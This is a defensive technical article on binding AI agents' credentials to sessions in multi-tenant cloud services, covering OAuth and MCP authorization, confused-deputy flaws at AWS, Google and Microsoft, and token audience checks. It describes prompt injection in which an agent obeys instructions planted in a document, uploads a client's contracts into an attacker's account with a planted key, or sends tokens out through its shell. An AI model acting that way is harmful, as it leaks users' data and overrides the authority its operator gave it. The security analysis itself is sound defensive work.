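# Binding credentials to sessions so that an AI agent's tool calls cannot act in another tenant's account

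## How an agent's tool call reaches a tenant's account

Cloud companies usually serve many customers from one copy of their software. A file-storage service, for example, may keep the documents of thousands of companies on the same machines, and its software selects whose files to open for each request. Each customer's separate account on such a service is called a tenant. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out on other systems. It reaches the service through the same interface as any other program, and the credential it sends determines which tenant it acts in. A credential is any secret that a service accepts as proof of a right to access. Binding credentials to sessions means ensuring that an agent working for one customer can use only the credential its operator issued for that work.

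In this example, Alder and Birch are tenants of the same file-storage service. An employee of Alder, an ordinary company, starts an agent and asks it to read a folder of contracts, write a summary and save it. That run, on behalf of one user in one tenant, is a session, and the credential Alder's systems issue to it is the session credential. Birch belongs to an attacker who signed up in the normal way. It has valid credentials for its own account, and the service has no reason to treat it differently from any other customer.

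### Keys and tokens

The simplest credential is an API key. An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that a service accepts from programs. A customer creates the key in the account settings and copies it into a program, which sends it with each request. The service looks up the account that created the key and opens that account. Many keys work until somebody revokes them.

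OAuth, the common standard for letting one program act for a person on another service, uses tokens that can expire. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, defines four roles. The resource owner can grant access, and in the example that is Alder's employee. The client is the application that wants access, which here means the agent; South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, likewise treats an agent that calls outside services as a client application. The resource server holds the files. The authorization server issues the tokens, and it may be the same server as the resource server or a separate one. In the commonest form of the exchange, a token comes about in six steps:

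1. The client asks for authorization, by sending the employee's browser to the authorization server.
2. The employee signs in there and approves, and the authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a code.
3. The client presents the code to the authorization server.
4. The authorization server authenticates the client, checks the code and issues an access token, sometimes with a refresh token that the client can later trade for a new access token.
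5. The client sends the access token to the resource server with its request.
6. The resource server validates the token and serves the request.

The employee takes part only in step 2. By step 6 the service has a string that either contains the details of the authorization in verifiable form or points to a record of them. The request reaches Alder's account because an Alder user approved the authorization. If the owner of Birch had approved it, the same request from the same agent would have reached Birch's account. It makes no difference who started the agent, on whose computer, or for what task.

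OAuth tokens are usually bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any party who has it can use without proving that they hold a cryptographic key. API keys work the same way. A sender-constrained token works only if the presenter proves that they hold a particular private key. One way to make such a token is DPoP, in which the client signs a small proof for each request.

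### Tool calls and the shell

A language model produces text, so it needs other software to act. That software shows the model a list of tools, each with a name and the arguments it takes. In a tool call, the model writes a structured request, and the software executes it and returns the result. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines the term broadly enough to cover anything the model causes outside itself, including a harmless read.

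The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the common standard for connecting agents to tools. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, and the project's July 2026 release announcement reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the protocol's three parts: a host, which is the application the user sees; a client inside the host; and a server, which offers the tools. The server may be a program on the user's machine or a remote service.

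A call to save a file includes the tool's name, its arguments, and metadata such as the client software's name and version. None of the required fields identifies the user's tenant. The client sends the token separately, in a header, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the token in every HTTP request to a server that uses OAuth. The July 2026 release also removed protocol-level sessions, so any copy of a server can answer any request. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) therefore describes credentials as "per-request input, not connection state".

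That design makes servers easier to run, but nothing in the protocol ties separate calls to the same run of an agent. That run is the session that matters here, and it exists only on the agent's side. If the agent sends one call with Alder's token and the next with Birch's, the server receives two correct requests from two customers.

There is often a second login as well. An MCP server may accept one credential from the agent and present a different one to the storage service behind it, and the second credential selects the tenant. South points out that MCP has not fully standardised how a server logs in to the services behind it, and that developers often build their own method.

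Many agents also have a shell, a command line from which they can run other programs. With a fixed "save file" tool, the developer decides which credential goes with the call, but an agent with a shell can write its own web request and include any credential it has read. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) reports that coding agents inherit whatever credentials are in the developer's environment, including login keys for other machines, access tokens for code repositories, and cloud profiles. Programs that the agent starts can read these credentials too, and the agent's own safeguards do not monitor what those programs do.

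The last element is prompt injection, in which an agent follows text in material it reads as if that text were an instruction from its user. Alder's employee asked for a summary of contracts. If an outsider wrote one of those contracts, they could put instructions in it, and the agent might carry them out using all the access the employee gave it. Surapani and colleagues class prompt injection as a way around authorization because it lets content with no authority of its own trigger actions under the user's authority.

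### How agents hold credentials today

The figures that later papers repeat most come from Astrix, which sells credential management for software agents. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) first published them on October 15, 2025. Astrix collected 5,205 code repositories from GitHub and used a language model to classify their README files. About 88% of the MCP servers required credentials. About 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, which are long-lived strings that a user creates for programs to use, and 8.5% used OAuth. Of the API keys, 79% reached the server through environment variables, which are named values that the operating system gives a program when it starts.

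Ganesan and others cite this as a study of 5,205 servers, but around 30% of the repositories did not contain a real MCP server, so the percentages are probably based on about 3,600. The classifier also put 26.4% in an "unknown" category, and Skverer warns that the 88% figure depends on the sort of yes-or-no judgement the classifier was likely to get wrong. The main finding holds even if every unknown server used OAuth, because the OAuth share would then reach only 35%, well short of 53%. But a README records what a developer tells users to do, and actual practice could be better or worse.

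Under MCP's authorization rules, local servers are supposed to take their credentials from the environment, so the figure for environment variables looks less like negligence. The environment is still an awkward place for a secret when the agent has a shell on the same machine. Static keys persist, according to Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), because many of the services that people want to connect do not support OAuth, which MCP adopted in March 2025.

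Remote servers show a different mixture. Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live ones through internet search engines for security researchers, of which 40.55% offered their tools with no authentication, 30.45% used OAuth and 29% used a static token or key. Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 internal customer records. *Exposed by Design* (2026), another audit of internet-facing servers, found a much lower share using OAuth, with 380 of 414 servers lacking it. The Astrix figure does not settle the disagreement, because Astrix looked mainly at what a server needs to access the service behind it, while these two studies measured how a client logs in to the MCP server. The count by Zhou and colleagues is probably the better guide because it covers far more servers.

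Secrets also leak into public code. GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting them, counted 28,649,024 new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved changes to code) during 2025. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) first gave that number on March 17, 2026, as a rise of 34% in a year. The report's chart shows 21 million for 2024, but GitGuardian had originally reported 23,770,171, which would make the rise about 21%. Public commits grew by 43% over the same period, so leaks per commit fell on either count. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) still uses the original 2024 count. It also notes that GitGuardian's data are a vendor's measurement, not a complete count, and that detecting a secret does not show that it worked.

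GitGuardian found 24,008 distinct secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub and confirmed that 2,117 were valid. It partly blames popular setup guides, which often recommend putting keys directly in those files. It also examined data from Shai-Hulud 2, a software supply-chain attack that stole credentials from developers' machines, and counted 33,185 distinct secrets across 6,943 compromised machines. Of those machines, 44% held more than ten secrets. The machines were not a random sample, and 59% were automated build systems, but this is the closest available inventory of the secrets an agent with shell access might find.

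### Three ways for the account to be wrong

With so many bearer credentials around, theft is the obvious danger. A thief can copy Alder's token from a log or configuration file and send it from another computer, and the storage service will give the thief access to Alder's account. Kenney and colleagues make this the last stage of their threat model, where a long-lived token works outside the agent, user and session that it came from. Such theft happens at scale. Ganesan reports that in a 2025 attack through the software package Nx, malicious versions of the package collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developer machines. A defence against theft has to establish who holds a credential, and a bearer token contains nothing that would help establish this.

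Data can also cross between tenants when nobody has stolen anything. Suppose the storage company adds a search service for all its customers, and the service has its own credential that can read both Alder's and Birch's files. The owner of Birch sends it a request that names one of Alder's folders. If the service fetches the folder without checking which tenant it is acting for, Birch receives Alder's contracts. Security engineers call such a service a confused deputy, meaning a program with wide authority that somebody misleads into using it for a person who lacks it. Surapani and colleagues argue that agents make this situation common because the party that chooses an action, the user who wanted it, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be different.

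In the remaining case, the agent works for Alder but presents Birch's credential. The attacker places a valid key for Birch's account where the agent will read it, with text that leads the agent to upload Alder's contracts using that key. The storage service accepts the key and saves the files in Birch's account, where the attacker can collect them. A file-upload incident involving Anthropic's agent Cowork followed this pattern. Alder's own credential never leaves the session, so protecting it more carefully would not prevent the upload. The tenant check also passes, because the key belongs to the account it is used to access. A defence needs to check whether the credential is the one the session was given. The storage service cannot do this alone, because nothing in the request identifies Alder.

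These questions suggest an order of work. The shared service comes first, because if it gives Alder's files to any customer who names them, securing the agent's token won't help. Engineers can then limit each token to one service, make sure it connects to the right account, and tie it to a private key so that a stolen copy of the token is useless. They can tie it to the key through the encrypted connection, a certificate or a signed proof. A key that the agent's shell can read or use freely gives much less protection, so keys and tokens have to move out of the shell's reach. The next step is to refuse credentials that the session never received. This requires a component outside the agent that can identify which credential belongs to the session and that the agent cannot bypass. Finally, engineers can test whether the bindings work and estimate what an agent that has read Birch's key could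 still do with it.

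## Making a shared cloud service check which tenant it acts for

The phrase "confused deputy" comes from a 1970s accident with a billing file. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts it as a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers all used the same compiler and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics on language use to a file in its own directory, so Tymshare's engineers gave it permission to write there. The billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the write destroyed the billing records.

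Hardy considers and rejects the obvious fixes. The compiler could not refuse to write in other people's directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. It could not refuse to write in its own directory either, because some users might have legitimate access to files in it. A list of forbidden files would need a new entry whenever somebody added a sensitive file. The output code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became unsafe only when engineers gave the compiler the licence for an unrelated purpose.

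Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the permissions of the user who ran it and the licence Tymshare had given it. The user chose the file, but the write succeeded because of the licence, and the compiler had no way to specify which authority to use.

Tymshare's engineers added a command that let a program select one of its two authorities before opening a file. A request for the billing file under the user's authority would then fail. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and the system had permissions other than file access. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. A user with no right to the billing file would have had no capability for it to pass to the compiler. Hardy's employer, Key Logic, made an operating system built on capabilities, which may help explain why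 his conclusion was so firm. The cloud protections below are closer to Tymshare's repair because they keep names and permissions separate and have a program state for whom it is acting.

### How a vendor enters a customer's AWS account

Suppose that Alder keeps its contracts in its own account at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and hires a search company to index them. AWS lets Alder grant access through a role instead of a permanent key. A role is an identity inside the customer's account with its own permissions, and its trust policy lists who may use it. Using a role in this way is called assuming it. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* describes an arrangement that, for Alder, would work like this:

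1. Alder creates a role that can read the contracts. The trust policy names the search company's AWS account.
2. Alder gives the search company the role's full name, which AWS calls an Amazon Resource Name.
3. The search company's software asks AWS to let it assume that role.
4. AWS confirms that the request comes from the account in the trust policy and issues temporary credentials.
5. The software uses those credentials to read the contracts.

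The owner of Birch then signs up with the same search company and enters the name of Alder's role when the form asks for one. Role names are not secret. Praetorian's *Alibaba Cloud Cross Account Trust*, an older security firm post about a similar system, notes that account numbers appear in public code and that customers usually keep the role name their vendor suggests. The search company asks AWS for credentials for Alder's role, and AWS issues them because the request comes from the account that the role trusts. Birch's owner can now search Alder's contracts.

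AWS correctly identified the search company as the requester, but the company uses the same account number for every customer, so the number doesn't show which customer a request is for. As at Tymshare, one party supplied the name and another supplied the permission.

### What the external ID adds

AWS's fix is a value called the external ID. The search company generates a different one for each customer and records it. Alder adds a condition to its trust policy so that AWS grants the role only if the request includes Alder's value. Whenever the search company requests a role, its software looks up which customer the request is for and sends that customer's external ID.

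Say that Alder's ID is 4417 and Birch's is 9026. The result then depends on how well both Alder and the search company have done their part:

| Situation | Role requested | External ID sent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder asks for a search | Alder's | 4417 | AWS grants access |
| Birch asks for a search | Birch's | 9026 | AWS grants access |
| Birch enters the name of Alder's role | Alder's | 9026 | AWS refuses, because Alder's policy requires 4417 |
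| Birch does the same, but Alder left out the condition | Alder's | 9026 | Birch can search Alder's contracts |
| Birch does the same, and the search company lets customers choose their IDs | Alder's | 4417, entered by Birch | Birch can search Alder's contracts |

The last row shows why the vendor has to generate the ID. If customers can choose their own, Birch's owner can enter Alder's ID along with Alder's role name. AWS therefore requires the vendor to control the IDs and give each customer a unique one.

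In the arrangement AWS recommends, the external ID's protection comes from the search company's own record of which customer is asking, and depends much less on keeping the ID secret. Birch's owner could know that Alder's ID is 4417 and still have no way to make the search company send it. An AWS blog post says the ID lets whoever assumes a role "assert the circumstances in which they are operating". That is more exact than calling the ID a kind of password, as some writers do. FireMon, a security company, calls it a shared secret, and Praetorian describes it as a random token with which a customer proves that it owns the account.

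Vendors have often got this wrong. According to FireMon, Praetorian found many that used default external IDs or let customers set a value that was not unique. Other products never checked whether the customer's trust policy enforced the ID, and some of the platforms were open to attack. A vendor can test this by requesting the role without the ID, which AWS should refuse if the policy enforces it.

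Evans points out in *Cloud Vendor Integrations Gone Wrong* that the external ID, even when everyone uses it properly, gives no protection if an attacker takes over the customer's login at the vendor, or the vendor's whole platform. It is also unavailable when a vendor outside AWS obtains the role with an identity token from its own login system. In that case, Evans suggests that the trust policy check another customer-specific value, such as the session name or the token's subject.

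An agent working for Alder cannot weaken the check, even with a shell, because the search company supplies the external ID and AWS compares it with Alder's policy. But if the search company runs its own agent to serve customers, and that agent has a shell and the company's AWS credentials, it can request a role itself with any external ID it has read. The ID would then no longer show which customer had asked. The company's ordinary software therefore has to identify the customer and request the role, and the agent should receive only the resulting temporary credentials. Hartman argues in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* that prompt injection can make an agent a confused deputy without any configuration error. MCP proxies, which pass an agent's requests on to other services, can also have a confused-deputy problem.

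Some other clouds had no external ID when security firms examined them. Tenable's *Wayward Sheriffs and Confused Deputies*, an older post, reports that Google Cloud had no built-in equivalent and that almost every vendor Tenable had seen asked customers for a permanent key. As one workaround, Tenable suggested that the vendor create a separate identity for each customer. Alder would then admit only the identity the search company used for Alder's work.

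Alibaba Cloud also lacked an external ID when Praetorian wrote, and had announced no plan to add one. Praetorian advised vendors to reject any new customer who names a cloud account that another customer has already connected. This would stop Birch's owner, but it would also prevent a legitimate customer from connecting the same account twice. Either provider may have changed its system since.

### When one AWS service calls another

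The same confusion can arise without an outside vendor. CloudTrail, an AWS service that records activity in a customer's account, can save its logs in a storage bucket that belongs to a different account. A company with many accounts might use this to collect all its logs in one place. The bucket's owner adds a policy that lets CloudTrail write to it.

AWS services identify themselves to each other with a service principal, and CloudTrail uses the same one for all its customers. If Alder's bucket accepts any write from CloudTrail, Birch's owner needs only the bucket's name to set up CloudTrail in Birch's account with that bucket as the destination. CloudTrail will then write Birch's logs among Alder's.

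When an AWS service makes such a call, it can include details of the customer it is acting for. The owner of the bucket can test those details with four conditions:

- `aws:SourceArn` limits access to calls made for one resource, such as a particular CloudTrail log.
- `aws:SourceAccount` limits it to calls made for one AWS account.
- `aws:SourceOrgID` limits it to accounts in one organisation, which is AWS's term for a group of accounts under common management.
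- `aws:SourceOrgPaths` limits it to one branch of an organisation.

Alder would require its own account number, and AWS would refuse the logs from Birch. The service making the call supplies the number, so Birch's owner cannot enter Alder's. That makes these conditions more dependable than an external ID, which depends on each vendor's software working correctly. AWS also recommends them for Bedrock, its service for running AI models, and considers a check on the exact resource the most effective.

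Large companies may have too many accounts to list. AWS introduced the two organisation-level conditions partly because long lists were hard to maintain and could push a policy over its size limit. Administrators can also apply the check to many accounts at once with a resource control policy, which is used in AWS data perimeters too.

AWS's example of such a policy blocks AWS services from accessing a company's buckets when they act for an account outside the company's organisation. It exempts requests that include no source account, so that services that don't supply one keep working, but this leaves those requests without this protection. AWS tells customers to check each service's documentation for the conditions it supports.

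Conditions in a customer's policy cannot help if the provider's own service fails to separate its customers. Datadog Security Labs' *A confused deputy vulnerability in AWS AppSync* (2022) reported an early example in AppSync, an AWS service for building APIs. The researchers found that they could use AppSync to assume roles in other customers' accounts if those roles trusted the service. AWS fixed the flaw and confirmed that nobody had used it against other customers.

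### Two flaws in Google's Apigee

Apigee is a Google service that stands between a company's internal systems and the people or programs that use them. Google runs it and gives each customer a separate set of resources. Researchers have reported two failures of that separation, and the reports are easy to confuse because both concern Apigee's analytics.

Omer Amiad of Focal Security found the earlier flaw, which was in Google's Apigee. Amiad explains in *GatewayToHeaven* that each customer had its own analytics pipeline, but the pipeline's identity could also read and write storage that all customers shared. An attacker who gained control of their own pipeline could therefore reach everyone's data. The US National Vulnerability Database entry, *CVE-2025-13292 Detail* (2025), describes the effect as unauthorised read and write access to other customers' analytics and access logs. Google fixed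 the flaw in an Apigee update and rated its severity 7.6 out of 10, which is high.

Amiad warns that the logs could include access tokens, which an attacker could use to impersonate a customer's users. In a later article, *Preemptively Mitigating Cross-Tenant Vulnerabilities*, Amiad explains that the shared storage held web addresses and their parameters, but not the headers or bodies of requests. A company that kept tokens out of its web addresses would therefore not have exposed them this way. Google found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw.

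Tenable reported the later flaw on June 4, 2026. Its *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Apigee Cross-Tenant Data Exfiltration via Confused Deputy* describes an analytics service with broad access to customers' storage. A customer could alter the query the service used to prepare that customer's statistics, and the service ran the altered query with its own credentials. This is very close to Hardy's story, because the attacker chose the file and Google's service had the permission. The service returned the contents as part of an ordinary report. The flaw exposed other customers' files and some of Google's shared infrastructure files. Google fixed it by adding strict validation to the queries.

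These are two separate flaws. Tenable's timeline lists the one it found as CVE-2026-12879, a public identifier assigned to a single security flaw. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-12879 Detail* (2026), Google patched that flaw on June 12, 2026, months after NVD published its entry on Amiad's finding. The flaws also involved different parts of Apigee, and Google's description of the later one mentions only the theft of data, not the ability to change it.

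Tenable and Google disagreed about how serious the 2026 flaw was. Tenable called it critical in its summary, although the advisory itself is labeled "Medium", and Google scored it 5.9, which is also medium. Google rated the possible loss of confidentiality as high but lowered the score because an attack was complex and required extensive privileges. After Tenable asked for an explanation, Google revised its assessment of the impact and paid Tenable an additional bounty.

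### Missing tenant checks at Microsoft

Microsoft Defender for Cloud can check a company's accounts on AWS, as well as on Microsoft's own cloud, for insecure settings. On February 7, 2024, Brandon Evans and Eric Johnson, who teach at the security training company SANS, reported a confused-deputy flaw in it. Evans describes the flaw as very similar to AWS's textbook case, except that the vendor and the customer were in different clouds. *Unauthorized Access to AWS Account Findings in Microsoft Defender for Cloud* (BrandonE, 2024), a vulnerability database entry, traces the flaw to a faulty configuration template that Microsoft had published for customers to use in their AWS accounts.

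Defender could therefore disclose one customer's security findings to another party. Such findings list weaknesses, so they would help an attacker. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and paid a bounty. The database entry rates it high and stresses that customers had rarely deployed the template and that disclosure was possible only in limited circumstances. According to the entry, the flaw was exploitable until March 7, 2024.

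According to Microsoft's *Authentication architecture for AWS connectors*, AWS grants Defender a role only after confirming that the login token is for the expected application and that Microsoft signed it. The role can also have conditions that exclude other Microsoft identities. These checks help establish that the request comes from Defender, but the document does not describe a value that identifies the customer Defender is working for. A cautious customer should look for one in the trust policy that the setup template creates.

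A far more serious flaw affected Entra ID, the Microsoft service in which organisations manage their users' accounts and logins. Dirk-jan Mollema of Outsider Security reported it in July 2025. Mollema's *One Token to rule them all* (2025) explains that Microsoft's services used undocumented "actor tokens" to act for a user when they called one another. Each token recorded the tenant it came from, but the Azure AD Graph API, an older interface to Entra ID, failed to check properly that the request was for that tenant's data.

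Mollema could therefore use a token from a test tenant to act as any user in another organisation's tenant, including its most powerful administrators, who can access email, files and anything else the organisation runs in Microsoft's cloud. The attack would probably not have worked against the separate clouds that Microsoft runs for some governments, but Mollema had no access to test this.

Mollema reported the flaw on July 14, 2025, and Microsoft had a fix in place worldwide three days later. In August it also stopped outside applications from obtaining actor tokens for the old interface. Tom Gallagher, a Microsoft vice-president, told The Stack, a technology news site, that the company had changed the faulty validation code and was speeding up its retirement of the older system. Microsoft's *MSRC_CVE-2025-55241* (2025) rates the flaw critical. The company first scored it 9.0, then raised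 the score to the maximum of 10.0 because it had mistakenly marked an attack as difficult.

### When the provider disputes the report

In the cases above, the provider accepted that it had a flaw to fix, but two reports from 2026 met a different response. Security researcher Justin O'Leary examined Microsoft's backup service for Kubernetes, a system for running software across a group of machines called a cluster. O'Leary reported that someone with permission only to manage backups could use the service to gain full control of a cluster. According to daily.dev, Microsoft rejected the report, saying an attacker would already need administrator access. O'Leary disputes this, and CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, independently confirmed the problem.

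Microsoft also maintained that it had made no changes to the product, but O'Leary found that the original method no longer worked and that the service now made additional permission checks. Aviatrix, a cloud security vendor, calls this a silent patch, but it is inferring that from the changed behaviour. CERT/CC could not issue a CVE number because Microsoft has the final decision for its own products, so the lack of a number is weak evidence for Microsoft's position. CERT/CC's confirmation gives O'Leary the better case on whether the problem existed, but it does not prove that Microsoft quietly fixed it.

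O'Leary's other report concerned a flaw in Config Connector, a Google add-on that lets companies manage Google Cloud resources through Kubernetes. Aviatrix says that the flaw let unauthorised users become owners of an organisation's whole Google Cloud account, and that Google did not acknowledge it as a vulnerability. Codekeeper's *'Confused Deputy' Vulnerabilities Found in Azure and Google Cloud* reports that neither Microsoft nor Google properly acknowledged O'Leary's findings.

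The Microsoft dispute is about whose permissions count. A provider can regard a powerful service as working correctly if a customer's administrator chose to install it and gave it access. O'Leary objects that a less privileged user can then use that access. The backup case concerns users within one customer's account, so even if O'Leary is right, it isn't evidence that Birch could reach Alder's data.

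### What a customer can check

Alder can inspect its own side of each connection. The trust policy for every role that a vendor can assume should require a value that the vendor generated for Alder alone. The policy for every bucket or other resource that an AWS service can use should limit which account or organisation the service can act for. Evans also advises customers to give vendors as few permissions as possible. A vendor that checks security settings, for instance, usually doesn't need to read the files. Customers should delete a vendor's role when they stop using the vendor, because otherwise the vendor can still enter the account.

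Alder cannot see whether the search company looks up the right customer before it sends an external ID. Alder can ask the company whether it does this and whether it tests that its customers enforce the ID. Only the search company can make sure that its software does both.

Amiad considers flaws inside the cloud provider's own services nearly impossible for a customer to prevent, but some choices would have reduced the damage from the 2025 Apigee flaw. Customers could keep secrets out of web addresses, switch off the analytics feature, and copy their logs to separate storage that an attacker could not alter. They could also run much of the system themselves with Apigee hybrid. Amiad reports that the 2025 flaw did not affect this version, and Google Cloud's *Apigee all release notes* state the same of the 2026 flaw. Apigee hybrid takes more work and skill to run, however, and Amiad still recommends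 the fully managed version for smaller organisations.

Customers could not protect themselves from the Entra ID flaw, because Actor tokens bypassed the access rules that administrators can set. Only Microsoft could close the gap. Microsoft checked its own internal records and reported that it had found no abuse. Mollema published a search that administrators could run for suspicious changes, but reading data through the old interface was not recorded in the customer's logs.

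## Limiting a token to one service and connecting the right account

The Entra ID flaw resulted from a single failed tenant check. A service has to make several checks like this on every call, and it can make them only if the token contains the details they require.

### What a service compares on each call

Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which are signed pieces of text made up of named fields called claims. Anyone who holds the token can decode it and read the claims, but changing one makes the signature invalid. *RFC 9068*, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), defines a format for JWT access tokens. It requires claims for the issuer (the authorization server that created the token), the expiry time, the user and the audience (the service the token is for). Duende Software's *Why a Standard JWT Access Token Matters* (2026) lists three more required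 claims, for the client, the time of issue and a unique identifier.

Decoded, the token for Alder's session might look like this, with "https" left off the addresses:

```json
{
  "iss": "login.storage.example",
  "aud": "files.storage.example/mcp",
  "sub": "user-2081",
  "tenant": "alder",
  "client_id": "contract-agent",
  "scope": "files:read files:write",
  "iat": 1796115600,
  "exp": 1796119200,
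  "jti": "7c1e-0042"
}
```

The token works from 09:00 to 10:00 UTC on December 1, 2026. The required claims do not include a tenant, so the storage company has added a tenant claim.

Suppose that the storage company also runs a messaging service, and that both services trust the same authorization server. Alder's agent sends its file token to the messaging service by mistake:

| Claim | What the service compares it with | File service | Messaging service |
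|---|---|---|---|
| `iss` | The authorization server it trusts | Match | Match |
| `aud` | Its own address | Match | No match, so it rejects the token |
| `exp` | The current time | Still valid | Still valid |
| `sub` | The users allowed to do what the request asks | Match | Match |
| `tenant` | The tenant that owns the requested data | Match for Alder's files | Match for Alder's messages |

A token issued for the messaging service fails only the audience check when someone presents it to the file service. If the services skipped that check, an attacker who broke into the messaging service could collect the tokens that arrive there and use them to open files.

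The issuer, audience and expiry checks need only the token and the service's own settings, but the user and tenant checks also depend on the request. If the agent used Alder's token to request one of Birch's folders, the token would be valid, so the service would have to check whether the folder belongs to Alder. In a walk-through that also uses a file store, the Agentic AI Foundation similarly notes that the store must still enforce its own policy after the authorization server issues a token.

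As with a planted API key, every comparison would succeed if Alder's agent used a token for Birch's account to save a contract there.

### Asking for a token for one service

*RFC 8707* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig) defines a parameter called `resource`, in which the client sends the service's address so that the authorization server can name the right service in the `aud` claim. The June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) already required clients to send this parameter. Under the July 2026 revision, the client must include it both when it asks for the user's approval and when it exchanges the resulting code for a token, even if the authorization server doesn't support the parameter.

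The client should give the most specific address it can. If a company runs several MCP servers under one domain name and distinguishes them only by path, a token for the whole domain could work at all of them.

The parameter also limits what a malicious MCP server can gain. Each MCP server specifies which authorization server the client should use, and a malicious one could specify the storage company's authorization server. But the client would request a token for the malicious server's own address, and the file service would reject that token.

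According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), the parameter provides this benefit only "when the Authorization Server supports the capability". If the authorization server ignores the parameter, the MCP server must find another way to verify that a token was meant for it, or refuse the token. WorkOS (2026), which sells login services to software companies, reports that developers still widely omit both the parameter and the audience check. WorkOS has a commercial reason to stress this, but its claim is easy to believe because many servers offer no authentication at all.

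An agent with a shell cannot switch off the audience check, because the service performs it. But the agent can send the token anywhere. MCP forbids clients from sending a server any token that did not come from that server's own authorization server, but a shell command bypasses the client software that this rule governs. If the agent sends Alder's file token to a machine that Birch's owner controls, that owner can present it to the file service, and the audience check will pass. A short token lifetime reduces the damage, and developers have proposed using DPoP with MCP so that a copied token would be useless on its own.

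### When an MCP server needs a second token

Alder's agent might call the search company's MCP server, which then has to fetch files from the storage service. To do this, the server acts as an OAuth client and obtains a separate token for the storage service. Forwarding the agent's token would be easier, but MCP forbids this practice, which it calls token passthrough. The server must also reject any token that is not meant for its own use.

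Model Context Protocol's security guidance gives several reasons not to forward tokens unchecked. The request could appear under the wrong program in the storage company's logs, which would complicate an investigation. The company's traffic limits may also depend on identifying the client. The storage company might assume that the search company had already checked the token, which would make the search company's server a confused deputy of the kind Hardy described. A thief could also take data out through a server that forwards tokens unchecked.

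Because of the ban, the search company's server holds storage tokens for many customers and has to choose the right one for each call. The audience check on the incoming token doesn't verify that choice. The server can choose safely if it looks up the storage token by the user and tenant in the verified incoming token. If it instead uses an account name from the tool call's arguments, anyone who can influence the agent can influence which token the server chooses.

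A proxy can also give an attacker access that the user never approved. A proxy often registers once with the storage company's authorization server and uses the same client ID for everyone. After Alder's employee approves the proxy, the authorization server may leave a cookie in the employee's browser and skip the approval page next time. If the proxy lets any program register with it, an attacker can register one and get the employee to follow a link. The authorization server then skips the approval page because the employee has already approved the proxy, and the proxy passes the resulting access to the attacker's program.

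MCP therefore requires these proxies to get the user's consent for each client before they contact the other service. The proxy must keep a list of the clients that each user has approved. Its consent page must name the client, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the result. The proxy must also check that this address exactly matches the registered one, without wildcards.

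*Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2026), an IETF working-group draft, allows a second solution, in which the proxy arranges for each client to have its own registration at every authorization server. The approval page there can then name the right client. Users see one approval page where they might otherwise see two, but someone has to create all the registrations. The draft also lets applications under the same administrative control, such as those of one tenant, share a consent decision.

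Client software also identifies itself to an authorization server with its own credentials, an ID and sometimes a secret, which are separate from the session credential. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* tells clients to keep each stored credential tied to the issuer that supplied it and never to use it with another. If an MCP server switches to a different authorization server, the client has to register again. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* applies the same rule to credentials that a developer arranged in advance. Without this rule, an MCP server could change its published settings to name an attacker's authorization server, and the client might send its secret there.

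The July 2026 revision also discourages the older automatic method of registering clients. It recommends a Client ID Metadata Document, which describes the client and is hosted at a public web address that also serves as the client's ID. Model Context Protocol (2026) lets clients use other methods if an authorization server does not support this one. The document cannot prove which program is listening on a user's computer, so one local program can still impersonate another. Authorization servers must show users the host name that will receive the authorization result, and they should add a warning when it is only the local machine.

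Some clients prove their identity with a signed statement instead of a secret, and that statement needs an audience too. Würtele and colleagues describe how a malicious authorization server can get a client to sign a statement that an honest server would accept. DPoP doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can pose as the client from the start. In the draft's preferred remedy, the client names the authorization server's issuer identifier as the statement's only audience.

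### Handles in place of protocol sessions

Before MCP dropped protocol-level sessions, the client sent a session ID in a header. Now a server that needs to remember something between calls creates its own identifier, called a handle, and returns it in a tool result, and the agent includes it as an ordinary argument in later calls. For a large upload, a storage service might return an upload number that the agent repeats with each part of the file.

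This moves the identifier to a less protected place, because a tool argument is text that the model reads and writes, and a handle in it can end up in a conversation log or a summary. Another customer might find the handle there, or guess it if the server numbers its uploads in order. If the storage service accepted the handle alone, Birch's owner could read or add to Alder's upload.

MCP requires servers with authorization to verify every request and forbids them from treating possession of a handle as proof of identity. It recommends that they generate handles at random and store each one with the user's ID from the verified token. A server that does this will refuse Alder's upload number if it arrives with Birch's token. If one person can work in several tenants, the stored record must also include the tenant.

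The same rule would stop an agent from starting an upload with Alder's token and continuing it with Birch's. The agent could still start a new upload with Birch's token, because the new handle would belong to Birch.

### Connecting the attacker's account by mistake

Every check so far relies on Alder's software holding a token for Alder's account. Whether it does depends on the step where the employee connects the account, and attackers can interfere with that step.

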